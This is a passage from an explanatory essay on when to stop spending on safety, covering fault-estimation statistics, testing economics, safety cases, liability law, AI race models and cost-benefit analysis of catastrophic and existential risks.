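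The tester can also estimate what more testing would achieve. The number of kinds not yet seen is about f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. If f₂ is 2 in the example, about six kinds remain unseen. Another 1,000 tests should reveal three or four of them and lower the chance that the next test finds a new kind from 0.5% to about 0.2%. The tester can then compare that gain with the cost of the extra tests.

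The computer scientist John Rushby argued in 1992 that nobody can extrapolate this way. An engineer who tests a bridge at a few critical points can predict how it behaves between them, because loads and stresses change smoothly. But a program may handle one input correctly and crash on the next. Böhme answered that the ecological estimates require only a sample, not smoothness, and that they had performed well on real programs.

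These estimates can still mislead when the sample is small. If every kind of fault found so far has appeared at least twice, f₁ is zero and so is the estimate. After 1,000 tests, an estimate of zero would be too optimistic, because a kind of fault with a 0.1% chance of appearing in each test has a 37% chance of not appearing in any of them.

### When is another test worth its price?

Dalal and Mallows (1988) treated testing as an economic decision. *Optimum Testing Time of Software using Size-Biased Concepts* (Chakraborty, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2019) describes its problem as a trade-off between the cost of testing and the expected loss from the faults that remain. Under the marginal rule from cost-benefit analysis, testing should then stop when another day of it would save less than it costs.

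Suppose a program starts with 100 faults, and testers have about a 5% chance of finding each remaining fault on any given day. Testing costs £2,000 a day, and a fault costs £10,000 more if customers find it first. Testing pays as long as the testers expect to find at least 0.2 faults a day, which is true for about 64 days. On average, about four faults then remain. If each missed fault cost £1 million instead, testing would pay for about 156 days and leave an average of 0.04 faults. Testing would last only about two and a half times as long, even though each missed fault cost 100 times as much.

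This treats all faults as equally easy to find and equally harmful, but one bug in a program's opening menu can cause more failures than 20 in a feature that hardly anyone uses. Chakraborty and colleagues object to counting faults at all. They define a bug's size as the number of inputs that would eventually reach it, and would stop testing when the total estimated size of the remaining bugs is small enough.

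They also call a bug on a rarely used path harmless. That may be true of an office program, but in a reactor's software, the rarely used path may be the one that shuts the reactor down.

*AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the economic rule to neural networks that recognise images. A fault here is an image the network misclassifies, and finding one costs money because a person has to supply the correct label. If a label costs c and finding a fault is worth v, testers should stop when the chance that the next image reveals a fault falls below c/v. At $1 a label and $20 a fault, the threshold is 5%.

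AdaStop starts with the images about which the network is least certain, since these are the most likely to be wrong. It estimates the current fault rate from the last 20 labels. Across three image collections and four network designs, it found 65–84% of the faults using 9–31% of the labels. In the main experiment, with 10,000 images and 1,196 faults, Shen and colleagues compared several rules:

| When to stop | Images labelled | Faults found | Net value |
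|---|---|---|---|
| Fault rate in the last 20 labels is below 5% | 23.5% | 79.0% | 16,552 |
| 50 labels in a row show no fault | 32.9% | 90.1% | 18,272 |
| 100 labels in a row show no fault | 56.1% | 98.8% | 18,015 |
| Never | 100% | 100% | 13,920 |

The economic rule did better than labelling everything, but worse than two cruder rules that ignore costs. Its threshold was right, but it stopped too soon because it estimated the fault rate poorly. The 50-in-a-row rule used about 940 more labels and found 133 more faults with them, a rate of 14%, when any rate above 5% justified more labelling.

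With only 20 labels, the estimated fault rate can only be a multiple of 5%. It falls below 5% only when all 20 labels show no fault, and at a true rate of 14% this happens by chance in about one of every 20 stretches of that length. Shen and colleagues found that every threshold from 1% to 5% stopped at the same place, and attributed this to sharp drops in the fault rate. The window size is enough to explain this, because each of those thresholds requires 20 labels in a row without a fault.

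The results were far worse when the images came in random order. The share of faults stayed at about 12% throughout, so it was worth labelling every image, but the rule stopped after about 1% of the images and missed nearly 99% of the faults.

Testing can itself hurt people. Morton and colleagues modelled a company that tests on public roads, earns a reward when it reaches the required confidence, and is penalised for every accident during testing. The company should never plan so many tests that the expected penalties exceed the reward. If the reward equals the penalty for nine accidents, and the car has had two accidents in 100 tests, the next round should have at most 450 tests. More testing of a dangerous car may therefore stop being worthwhile even though the car has never been shown to be safe.

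### Why a plateau can mislead

Searches often level off because the method has found everything it can. Böhme gives the example of file formats that begin with a fixed sequence of characters. A program rejects any file without the right opening, so random inputs almost never reach the code after that check. The fuzzer must also detect the faults it triggers. A tool that detects memory errors may miss an input that gives an ordinary user an administrator's powers, so the estimates cover only the kinds of fault the tool can detect.

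The same happens when people look for hazards. If two teams study a site separately, the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate how many hazards both have missed. Suppose the first team lists 30 hazards and the second 24, with 20 on both lists. The second team found two thirds of the first team's hazards. If it also found two thirds of all the hazards, there are 36 in total, of which the teams have found 34. But if both teams were trained in the same way, they may overlook the same things, as the student programmers did, and the true total will be higher.

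Outside reviewers can help test whether the returns have run out. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) cites an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers' different mindset, since they weren't trying to confirm that the system was safe. An internal search could have stopped finding new risks long before anyone noticed that one.

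Testers can also check a method by planting known faults in a program. If the tests find only 8 of 20 planted faults, a lack of new discoveries is weak evidence that few real faults remain. The evidence is stronger if the tests find 19, although planted faults may be easier to find than real ones.

Even a method that works can miss rare faults. A fault that appears once in 100,000 tests has a 90% chance of not appearing in 10,000. The testers can probably ignore such a fault if it costs £100 each time, but if it kills 50 people, it may account for most of the remaining risk. They can't tell this from the number of faults found so far.

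The tests may also differ from real use. If 1% of the real emergencies at a plant are of a type its simulator never produces, the protection software could pass all 4,603 tests and still fail in every emergency of that type. Its true failure probability would then be at least 1%, ten times the limit the tests seemed to confirm.

It is particularly hard to tell when the returns have run out in automated driving. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, reviewed 86 papers on how to find dangerous situations for testing. They describe the number of possible situations as virtually infinite, and they knew of no method that completely defines the conditions in which a car is meant to operate. A tester therefore can't tell what share of those conditions the tests have covered.

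A clean safety record also applies only to the system and its surroundings as they were at the time. New software, an ageing valve or houses built beside the site can raise the risk, so an operator who has stopped adding measures still has reason to keep checking whether the risk has changed.

### 95% confidence from seven parts

Where direct tests can't settle the matter, engineers write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. They could stop adding measures once they are confident enough in the argument. Barrett and colleagues examined how this might work for advanced AI, using part of a published safety case about cyberattacks.

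The part they chose claims that, if criminals began using an AI system for a new kind of attack, the developer would detect this and take the system offline within seven days. The argument has three steps: detect the attack within a day, revise the safety case within five days, and switch the system off within one more day. Each step needs evidence and a reason why that evidence is good enough. The argument also needs a reason why the three steps together are sufficient, which makes seven components in total.

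If the components are independent and all of them must hold, the confidence in the whole is the product of the confidence in each. For 95% overall, with equal confidence p in each component,

p⁷ = 0.95, and so p ≈ 0.993.

Every component therefore needs about 99.3% confidence. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts instead of multiplying the probabilities, gives almost the same figure. With the lower confidence values that Barrett and colleagues chose as an illustration, multiplying gave only 20% and the cautious method gave zero.

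By the formula for future successes, about 140 tests without a failure would justify 99.3% confidence that a relief valve will open next time. But nobody has 140 new kinds of cyberattack to try on a monitoring team. A full safety case also has far more than seven components, and with 70, each would need about 99.93%.

The requirement depends on the argument's structure. If two separate arguments each give 80% confidence in the same claim, and either would be enough, the combined confidence is 96%, provided the arguments don't share a mistake. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their components aren't fully independent either, since the same budget and people may support several steps.

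A stopping rule based on such a figure can reward teams for overlooking assumptions. If a team has reached 95% and then notices an eighth assumption that it believes with 99% confidence, the total falls to 94% and the team has to continue, while a team that never noticed the assumption may stop. Barrett and colleagues recognise that more thorough cases tend to get lower scores. The method's creators suggest correcting for this by hand, but a team under pressure to finish could use the correction to reach its target.

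The risk can also be much higher than a safety case states, even when its readers are confident in it. Suppose a safety case puts the chance of an accident at 1 in a million a year, and its readers are 95% confident that the argument is right. If the true chance would be 1 in 1,000 when the argument is wrong, the overall chance is about 1 in 20,000 a year, nearly all of it from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong. Another measure that made the stated risk ten times smaller would hardly change the overall risk, unless it also worked in the cases that the argument had overlooked.

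Barrett and colleagues suggest that a confidence figure could help engineers decide when to stop working on the safety of less critical systems. They expect that the most critical systems will always need maximum effort. Requiring maximum effort avoids relying on a doubtful number, but it leaves the developers of those systems without a stopping point, because a determined reviewer can nearly always raise another doubt.

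## Do those who pay for safety stop too early?

A company that decides for itself when to stop adding safety measures may count only the harm it will have to pay for. An accident at the example site would kill ten people, but the operator would bear only the cost of compensation, repairs and lost business. The rest of the harm would fall on the victims, their families and public services.

Suppose the operator bears a share s of the harm. On the exponential curve, it stops when the next pound removes less than a pound of its own losses, so it spends

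x = ln(s·k·V·R₀)/k.

The initial harm V·R₀ is again £800,000 and 1/k is £50,000.

| Share of the harm that the operator bears | Spending | Value of remaining harm | Operator's own bill | Total bill for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | £139,000 | £50,000 | £189,000 | £189,000 |
| Half | £104,000 | £100,000 | £154,000 | £204,000 |
| A quarter | £69,000 | £200,000 | £119,000 | £269,000 |
| A sixteenth | £0 | £800,000 | £50,000 | £800,000 |

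An operator that bears a quarter of the harm is correct that stopping at £69,000 is in its own financial interest. The next pound would prevent £4 of harm, but only £1 of that would have fallen on the operator.

Real employers may bear less than a quarter of the harm. HSE estimates that injuries and ill health from work cost Britain £22.9 billion in 2023/24. Employers bore £4.3 billion of this, or about 19%, while the government bore £5.2 billion and individuals bore £13.4 billion, mostly as human costs. An operator that bore 19% of the harm at the example site would spend about £55,000. The 19% is an average over all workplaces, and it leaves out any extra wages that employers pay to attract people to dangerous jobs. It also doesn't show that employers spend too little, because the law requires them to take precautions that their own losses wouldn't justify.

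### Making the company pay

One remedy is to make companies compensate their victims. Under the rule of negligence, a company pays only if it took too little care. The best-known test of how much care is enough comes from the American judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*. A barge loaded with flour had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was away. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

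B < P·L.

LSD.law's guide for law students to *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* says the court found the barge's owner partly to blame because keeping an attendant aboard would have cost less than the expected loss.

This is the marginal rule of cost-benefit analysis used as a legal test. At the example site, it would be negligent to leave out the measure that costs £30,000 and removes £40,000 of harm, but not to leave out measure C, which costs £80,000 and removes £20,000 of harm. ALARP with a factor of 10 requires measure C as well.

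Strict liability and negligence both lead an operator on the smooth curve to spend £139,000, provided it can afford to pay for the harm it causes. Under strict liability, a company pays for that harm however careful it was. The operator therefore bears the whole £189,000, and spending £139,000 keeps that total as low as possible. Under negligence, the operator owes nothing for the accidents that still happen if it spends £139,000, but owes for all of them if it spends less.

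The two rules differ in who bears the remaining £50,000 of harm, and this affects whether the site stays open. Suppose the site would earn £160,000 before any spending on safety. Under negligence, the operator makes a profit of £21,000 and stays open, although safety and accidents together cost £189,000. Under strict liability, it would lose £29,000 and close.

### Companies too poor to pay

Neither rule works fully on a company that can't pay what it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses such companies, which lawyers call "judgment proof". An owner with $30,000 treats an accident that causes $100,000 of harm the same as one that causes $30,000, because the owner would lose the same amount in either.

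An accident at the example site would cause £20 million of harm, counting ten deaths at £2 million each. A company with £5 million in assets can lose only a quarter of the harm, so under strict liability it spends £69,000, as in the table above. The next table applies Shavell's reasoning to companies of other sizes. It assumes that spending lowers the probability of the accident, that the company cares only about its average loss, and that the spending doesn't reduce the assets available to pay victims.

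| Company's assets | Spending under strict liability | Spending under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| £1 million | £0 | £0 |
| £5 million | £69,000 | £69,000 |
| £10 million | £104,000 | £139,000 |
| £20 million | £139,000 | £139,000 |

A negligence rule works better for the £10 million company because taking full care frees it from liability. Full care costs it £139,000, while the cheapest option short of full care costs £154,000, with £104,000 in spending and £50,000 in expected damages. With these numbers, any company worth more than about £7.4 million takes full care under negligence, even though a company at that threshold could pay for little more than a third of the harm.

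This advantage depends on the third assumption. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later reply to Shavell, finds that strict liability can produce more care than negligence when care costs money. If an accident bankrupts a company under strict liability, the company would have lost the money it spent on care anyway, so care effectively costs it less. A company that has taken the care that negligence law requires keeps its remaining assets after an accident, so it bears the full cost of care.

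Companies with few assets also have little reason to buy liability insurance. For the owner with $30,000, seven tenths of the premium would cover losses the owner wouldn't have to pay if uninsured. Governments can make insurance compulsory, and this works well if the insurer can see how careful the company is and charge accordingly. Shavell shows that if the insurer can't, a fully insured company takes no care at all, which is worse than leaving it uninsured. An insurer can easily check whether a plant has a relief valve, but it is harder to judge how well the plant trains its staff.

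The other remedies have drawbacks too. A government could require companies to hold assets as large as the harm they might cause, but this would exclude a chemical company that could easily pay the expected harm of $100,000 but doesn't have $2 million in reserve. Courts could make a parent company pay for harm its subsidiary causes, which helps if the parent has money and controls what the subsidiary does. The threat of prison can influence managers who have nothing else to lose, though criminal penalties are costly to impose. Direct regulation takes effect before anyone gets hurt, but the regulator has to know which measures are worth having, and a company that obeys doesn't pay for the harm that remains.

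Shavell's analysis supports HSE's policy of holding rich and struggling companies to the same standard. If poverty were an excuse, a careful company would have to compete with poorer rivals that could legally skip the measures it takes. The companies with the least to lose from an accident would have the weakest duty to prevent one, and owners could reduce their duties by splitting a business into small companies with few assets.

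The policy can close a business that is worth keeping. If an operator can't afford measure C and shuts down, society loses whatever the site produced, all to remove £20,000 of harm. HSE makes one concession, based on what a business does rather than how much money it has. If a company couldn't carry on the essence of its business without a particular design, HSE can't reject that design, and the question becomes how to make it as safe as reasonably practicable. HSE expects such cases to be rare.

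### When the answer depends on the neighbour

A company that could pay for any accident may still stop adding safety measures too early because other companies have stopped. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) gives the example of airlines deciding whether to screen baggage for bombs. An airline can screen the bags that its own passengers check in, but not those that arrive from another airline just before departure. The paper cites the bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in December 1988, which was in a bag checked in at Malta and transferred without inspection at Frankfurt and London.

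Suppose a bomb would cost either of two airlines 1,000. An airline that doesn't screen has a 0.2 chance of loading a bomb onto its own plane, and a 0.1 chance of receiving one from the other airline if that airline doesn't screen either. Kunreuther and Heal chose these large probabilities for illustration. A second bomb on the same plane does no further damage.

If the other airline screens, an airline's own screening removes its whole expected loss of 0.2 × 1,000 = 200. If the other doesn't screen, the unprotected airline expects to lose

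0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 280.

Screening would still leave the airline with an expected loss of 100 from transferred bags, so screening is now worth only 180. This is 20 less than before because some of the bombs that screening stops would have been on planes that a transferred bomb would have destroyed anyway.

At a price of 190, each airline faces these expected costs:

| | The other airline screens | The other airline doesn't screen |
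|---|---|---|
| This airline screens | 190 | 290 |
| This airline doesn't screen | 200 | 280 |

If both airlines screen, one that stopped alone would raise its own cost from 190 to 200. If neither screens, one that started alone would raise its own cost from 280 to 290. Game theorists call both outcomes equilibria, because neither airline gains by changing its choice alone. The airlines can therefore remain stuck at 280 each when they could both be paying 190.

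An airline in that position could truthfully tell a regulator that screening costs 190 and saves it only 180. The claim would stop being true as soon as the other airline began to screen. An analyst who counted both airlines' losses would find screening worthwhile even if only one airline did it, because it also saves the other airline 80 and so reduces total losses by 260.

This differs from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does. The airlines would be in a prisoner's dilemma if screening cost between 200 and 280. At a price of 190, each airline will screen if it believes the other's promise to do so. A fine of slightly more than 10 for not screening would also be enough, and no airline would have to pay it. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the airlines' trade association could require screening and let its members refuse bags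 from airlines that don't comply.

Making each airline liable for the damage its bags do to others would raise the value of screening to 300. But investigators would have to find out which bag held the bomb, which took many months after Lockerbie.

The problem can be much worse when one failure spreads to everybody. A bomb explodes only once, but a virus on one computer can infect a whole network. With the same probabilities, if no other computer is protected, protecting one among ten is worth only about 77, and protecting one among fifty is worth about 1. Each owner then has almost no reason to go first, although once everyone has protection, nobody has a reason to remove it. Wharton Magazine's *At Risk* describes the mixture of regulation, insurance and third-party inspections that Kunreuther and Heal recommend.

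### Racing to finish first

Safety measures can also slow a company down, which matters if the first to finish gets most of the reward. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the precipice* (2013; journal version 2016) for teams competing to build the first powerful AI, but the model also fits other technology races.

Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. With an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

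Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Taking a win from a rival is worth e if the project succeeds, so the expected gain is ε·s·e/μ. The team also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. It stops cutting safety when these are equal:

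s = μ/(e·n),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. When every team can see every capability, the strongest team wins, and its safety depends on the size of its lead over the second. Setting μ to 1 gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
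| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity increase the danger here, though more teams can reduce it if each knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. More surprisingly, knowledge also increases the danger, because a leader who sees a close rival has a reason to take risks. The teams cut safety even though they would lose everything they could have won if a disaster happened.

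The result depends on the strong assumptions that safety always slows a team down and that each team makes one decision and can't respond to what the others do. It also assumes, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, that a disaster hurts all teams equally. In the model of *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk instead falls only on the team that took it, which gives that team more reason to be careful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can change the outcome. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing isn't in a competitor's interest at all, partly because it makes rivals more likely to race.

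In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. If the leader gets too far ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. When that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and the firms hold back. In between, both outcomes are possible, as with the two airlines. They also find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, whereas in the older model ignorance made everyone safer. The results differ because firms in the newer model can respond to what they see, so when capabilities are visible, a firm that breaks away can't build much of a lead before its rival notices.

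Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models this effect with three racing labs. They pass through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research they take 69 months, and the chance falls to about 4%. These figures illustrate the model and don't estimate the real risk, because Gan assumed the 18 months and the 75%, and set the strength of competition so that the labs would choose to race at that speed. The comparison between policies is more informative. Making every lab devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, without limiting speed, lowers the chance only to about 54%.

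*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little evidence about how people behave in such races. Participants based their choices on what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. This supports the idea that competition changes how much risk people take, but the participants had far less at stake than a real developer, and no customers, lawyers or regulators to worry about.

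### People who take the blame but don't pay

A regulator or a safety manager may have the opposite problem and stop too late. If ten people die, investigators will ask who turned down the measure that might have saved them. There will probably be no inquiry when a company wastes £100,000 on a measure that does almost nothing, and the money comes out of someone else's budget.

On the exponential curve, an inspector who counts all of the harm but only a quarter of the cost would continue until spending reached about £208,000. The remaining harm would be £12,500, and the total bill would be about £32,000 higher than necessary. An operator that counts all of the cost but only a quarter of the harm raises the total bill by about £81,000. Ignoring part of the harm is therefore more expensive on this curve than ignoring the same share of the cost, which is a reason to lean towards safety when nobody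 can get the balance exactly right. However, an inspector who ignored enough of the cost could still raise the bill by more than this operator does.

People who fear a large loss may spend too much on safety. Shavell notes that under strict liability, an uninsured owner who dislikes risk and has just enough money to pay for the harm would presumably take more than the efficient amount of care. Such an owner might pay £2 to remove £1 of expected loss if an accident would ruin them.

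The evidence of overspending is mostly indirect. The American survey of life-saving measures and the complaints about British nuclear regulation both suggest that some rules require too much, but neither shows how often this happens. CC Consulting's *HSE Reviews of Key Safety Regulations Signal Change Ahead* (2026) reports that HSE is asking for evidence of administrative requirements that don't clearly reduce risk, including in the rules on lifting equipment and pressure systems. That request doesn't show that such requirements are widespread. None of this evidence shows whether overspending comes from fear of blame or from other causes, such as mistaken estimates of risk or a public that wants more protection from some dangers than from others.

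The evidence that companies stop too early has a similar gap. HSE's figures show that employers bear a small part of the harm, which gives them a reason to underspend, but the figures don't show how many still underspend with legal requirements in place.

Having someone else review the decision can limit excessive caution. The British government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*, written for the nuclear industry, calls for ways to get a second opinion or raise concerns. This could help a manager who thinks a measure is pointless but doesn't want to be the only person to refuse it. The reviewer would also need to care about the cost, since a second person who fears blame is likely to give the same answer.

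At the same plant, a company may spend too little on a hazard that inspectors never ask about and too much on one they ask about every year. Even if its total safety budget were right, moving some of the money from the second hazard to the first would save lives.

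## Where should spending stop when the harm could be catastrophic?

A cost comparison is easiest to trust when accidents are small and common enough to learn from. After a relief valve fails at one plant, engineers elsewhere can check their own valves and analysts can correct their estimates. An accident that could kill millions of people may have no precedent, and there may be no chance to improve the safety measures afterward.

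Such accidents can also make up most of the expected harm. Suppose that accidents killing at least N people happen F(N) times a year, and that

F(N) = C/N,

where C is the yearly number of fatal accidents of any size. Accidents with at least 1,000 deaths are then a thousandth as frequent as fatal accidents in general. Adding up F(N) for every N gives the expected deaths per year. If no accident can kill more than 1,000 people, the total is about 7.5C. If the largest could kill all 8 billion people alive, the total is about 23C, three times as much. If the frequency fell only with the square root of N, the same change would multiply the expected deaths by almost 3,000.

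Records of ordinary accidents can't show how likely a catastrophe is. If none has happened in 50 years, the rule of three gives 95% confidence only that the yearly probability is below about 6%. An accident that would kill everyone will never appear in the record, because no one would survive to read it.

### Does a death count for more in a large accident?

Safety engineers call the chance of killing many people at once "societal risk". They usually show it on an FN curve, which plots F(N), the frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, against N. TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria* describes a common way to judge such a curve, in which a regulator draws two lines on the graph to separate the same three regions that HSE uses for the risk to one person.

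The slope of the lines determines how much weight large accidents get. HSE gives only one point, a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents that kill 50 or more people. The table extends it in two ways, neither official.

| Deaths | Limit if ten times the deaths requires a tenth of the frequency | Limit if ten times the deaths requires a hundredth of the frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 5,000 a year |
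| 500 | 1 in 50,000 a year | 1 in 500,000 a year |
| 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 a year | 1 in 50 million a year |

For accidents of exactly these sizes, the limits in the middle column all allow 0.01 expected deaths a year, so every death counts the same. The limits in the right column allow one-hundredth as many expected deaths from an accident that kills 5,000 as from one that kills 50.

A regulator can also give large accidents more weight by raising the disproportion factor. According to a passage quoted in HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, judgements of gross disproportion should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". This fits HSE's example of the chemical plant, where the severe consequences of an explosion justified a factor of 10.

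One argument for the extra weight is that a large accident does harm that a count of deaths leaves out. It may overwhelm hospitals, kill the neighbours who would have looked after survivors, or make the public reject a whole industry. These losses are real, but an analyst could count them directly, whereas a general multiplier would also apply to large accidents that don't cause them.

The argument against giving catastrophes extra weight is that it leads to more deaths on average. Suppose a regulator can afford either a measure that prevents ten separate deaths or one that removes a 1 in 100 chance of an accident killing 500 people. The second measure prevents only five expected deaths, so a regulator who chooses it to avoid a disaster accepts five more expected deaths.

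It isn't clear that people want this trade. Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, reviewed studies of people's attitudes to social risks and found more evidence against an aversion to catastrophes than for it. Some people may even prefer to share a risk. For example, two climbers might have to choose between roping together, with a 50% chance that both die, and climbing separately, in which case exactly one of them, determined by chance, will die. The expected number of deaths is one either way, but some pairs would choose the rope so that neither has to survive the other.

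An accident that ended humanity would also prevent future generations from being born. Whether that makes it worse than 8 billion separate deaths depends on how much those generations count, which surveys about ordinary accidents don't measure.

### When the expected loss has no limit

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that the expected loss from climate change might have no upper limit. His result, known as the dismal theorem, concerns losses of income. The expected number of deaths among people now alive always has an upper limit, because an accident can't kill more people than there are.

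An extra pound matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Economists often assume that halving someone's income makes an extra pound worth four times as much to them, and that cutting their income to a tenth makes it worth 100 times as much. Suppose, for illustration, that each further tenfold fall in the world's income is ten times less likely than the last. The table shows what a pound set aside today would be worth if people could still use it after such a collapse.

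| Income falls to | Probability | Worth of an extra pound | Probability × worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1 in 100 | £100 | £1 |
| 1/100 | 1 in 1,000 | £10,000 | £10 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | £1 million | £100 |
| 1/10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | £100 million | £1,000 |

Each row adds ten times as much as the one before, so the total has no limit. The next pound set aside always appears to be worth more than a pound spent today, so the marginal rule never gives a stopping point.

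This happens because the distribution has a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes become less likely only slowly. With a bell curve of known width, the probabilities would shrink fast enough to keep the total finite. But Weitzman argued that researchers have to estimate the width from limited observations, and allowing for the error in that estimate makes the tail fat.

Weitzman made the total finite by limiting how bad the loss could get, and he did not conclude that society should spend everything. But the answer then depends heavily on that limit. In the table, the total is £111 if the limit comes after the third row and £1,111 if it comes after the fourth.

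The climate economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under special assumptions. The tail has to be fat enough, and the worth of an extra pound has to rise without limit as income approaches zero. The second assumption is doubtful because people drive to the shops despite a small chance of dying on the way, so they evidently don't treat their own death as an infinite loss. The theorem could also justify unlimited spending against asteroids or any other catastrophe with a fat tail.

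An infinite expected loss doesn't help in choosing between measures either. A measure that halves the risk looks no better than one that removes a millionth of it, because both leave an infinite expected loss. Nordhaus's objection is a good reason to reject the infinity, but Weitzman's warning still applies to finite estimates, because the worst outcomes can dominate the total expected loss and the evidence about them is the weakest.

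### Spending against a 1% risk of extinction

An analyst who values deaths at a finite price avoids the infinity, but the amounts are still very large. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, made this calculation for the risk that advanced AI kills everyone. American government agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million. Removing a 1% risk of death is therefore worth

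1% × $10 million = $100,000

to each person, which is more than the yearly American GDP of about $85,000 per person. If the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, this could justify spending 5–10% of income every year until then.

The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, like the "maximum benefit" in American nuclear regulation. Money may remove only part of it, and Jones's model therefore uses the curve

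δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α measures how effective the spending x is. The formula adds a floor to the exponential curve from cost-benefit analysis, because even unlimited spending leaves a risk of (1 − φ)δ₀.

In Jones's main case, the initial risk is 1% and the danger comes after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Spending 10% of GDP a year for ten years would therefore lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Doubling that to 20% a year would lower it only to 0.625%.

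Two things limit the spending. Each further dollar removes less risk, and people miss each further dollar more as they give up more of their income. Jones finds that the best amount is 15.8% of GDP a year, which would leave a risk of 0.67%. His other cases change one assumption at a time:

| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
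| The initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| The initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Spending is lower than in the main case when money is much less effective, because weak measures aren't worth as much money. It is also lower when money is much more effective, because strong measures remove most of the removable risk sooner. The same pattern appears in Gordon and Loeb's model of computer security.

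The best amount can also be zero. According to Jones, this happens approximately when

ξ × T × W < 1,

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years until the danger, and W is the value of removing all the removable risk, in years of GDP. In the main case, W is 0.6 and the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be 0.3 and even the first dollar would remove less than a dollar's worth of risk. A 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction would then justify no spending at all, because the available measures would be too weak.

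Jones also ran 10 million simulations in which these quantities varied. For example, the initial risk ranged from 0 to 2%, and the share of it that spending could remove ranged from 0 to 100%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in about a third of the simulations and at least 1% of GDP in about two thirds. When the initial risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

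Gilson (2026) reports that 1% of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, and quotes Jones as saying that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Jones's model supports this if money can buy a reasonable amount of safety, but nobody has measured how much it buys. The average of 8.1% depends on the ranges Jones chose. He also assumes that hundreds of billions of dollars would follow the same smooth curve, but a research field growing that fast might soon run out of qualified people to hire.

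Jones compares this result with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. The comparison makes the result less surprising, but Jones acknowledges that there is little to suggest 4% was the right amount.

Jones's main case gives no value to future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending against catastrophes. They think an argument that relies on the vast number of possible future people goes too far, because it would require extreme sacrifices from people alive now. In Jones's equation, for example, if the value at stake were a thousand times higher than in his main case, the best level of spending would be more than three quarters of GDP.

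### When the price of safety is delay

Safety measures can also cause delay. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how long to postpone an AI far more capable than any human while researchers make it safer. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left to live, that a successful launch would raise this to 1,400 years through medical advances, and that a failed launch would kill everyone.

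If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would increase life expectancy as long as the probability of failure x satisfied

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, as long as x was below about 97%. Waiting is usually better than launching at such a high risk, if safety work reduces it. But about 2.5% of people die in each year of waiting.

Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk of failure. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies launching when the risk has fallen to

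P = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

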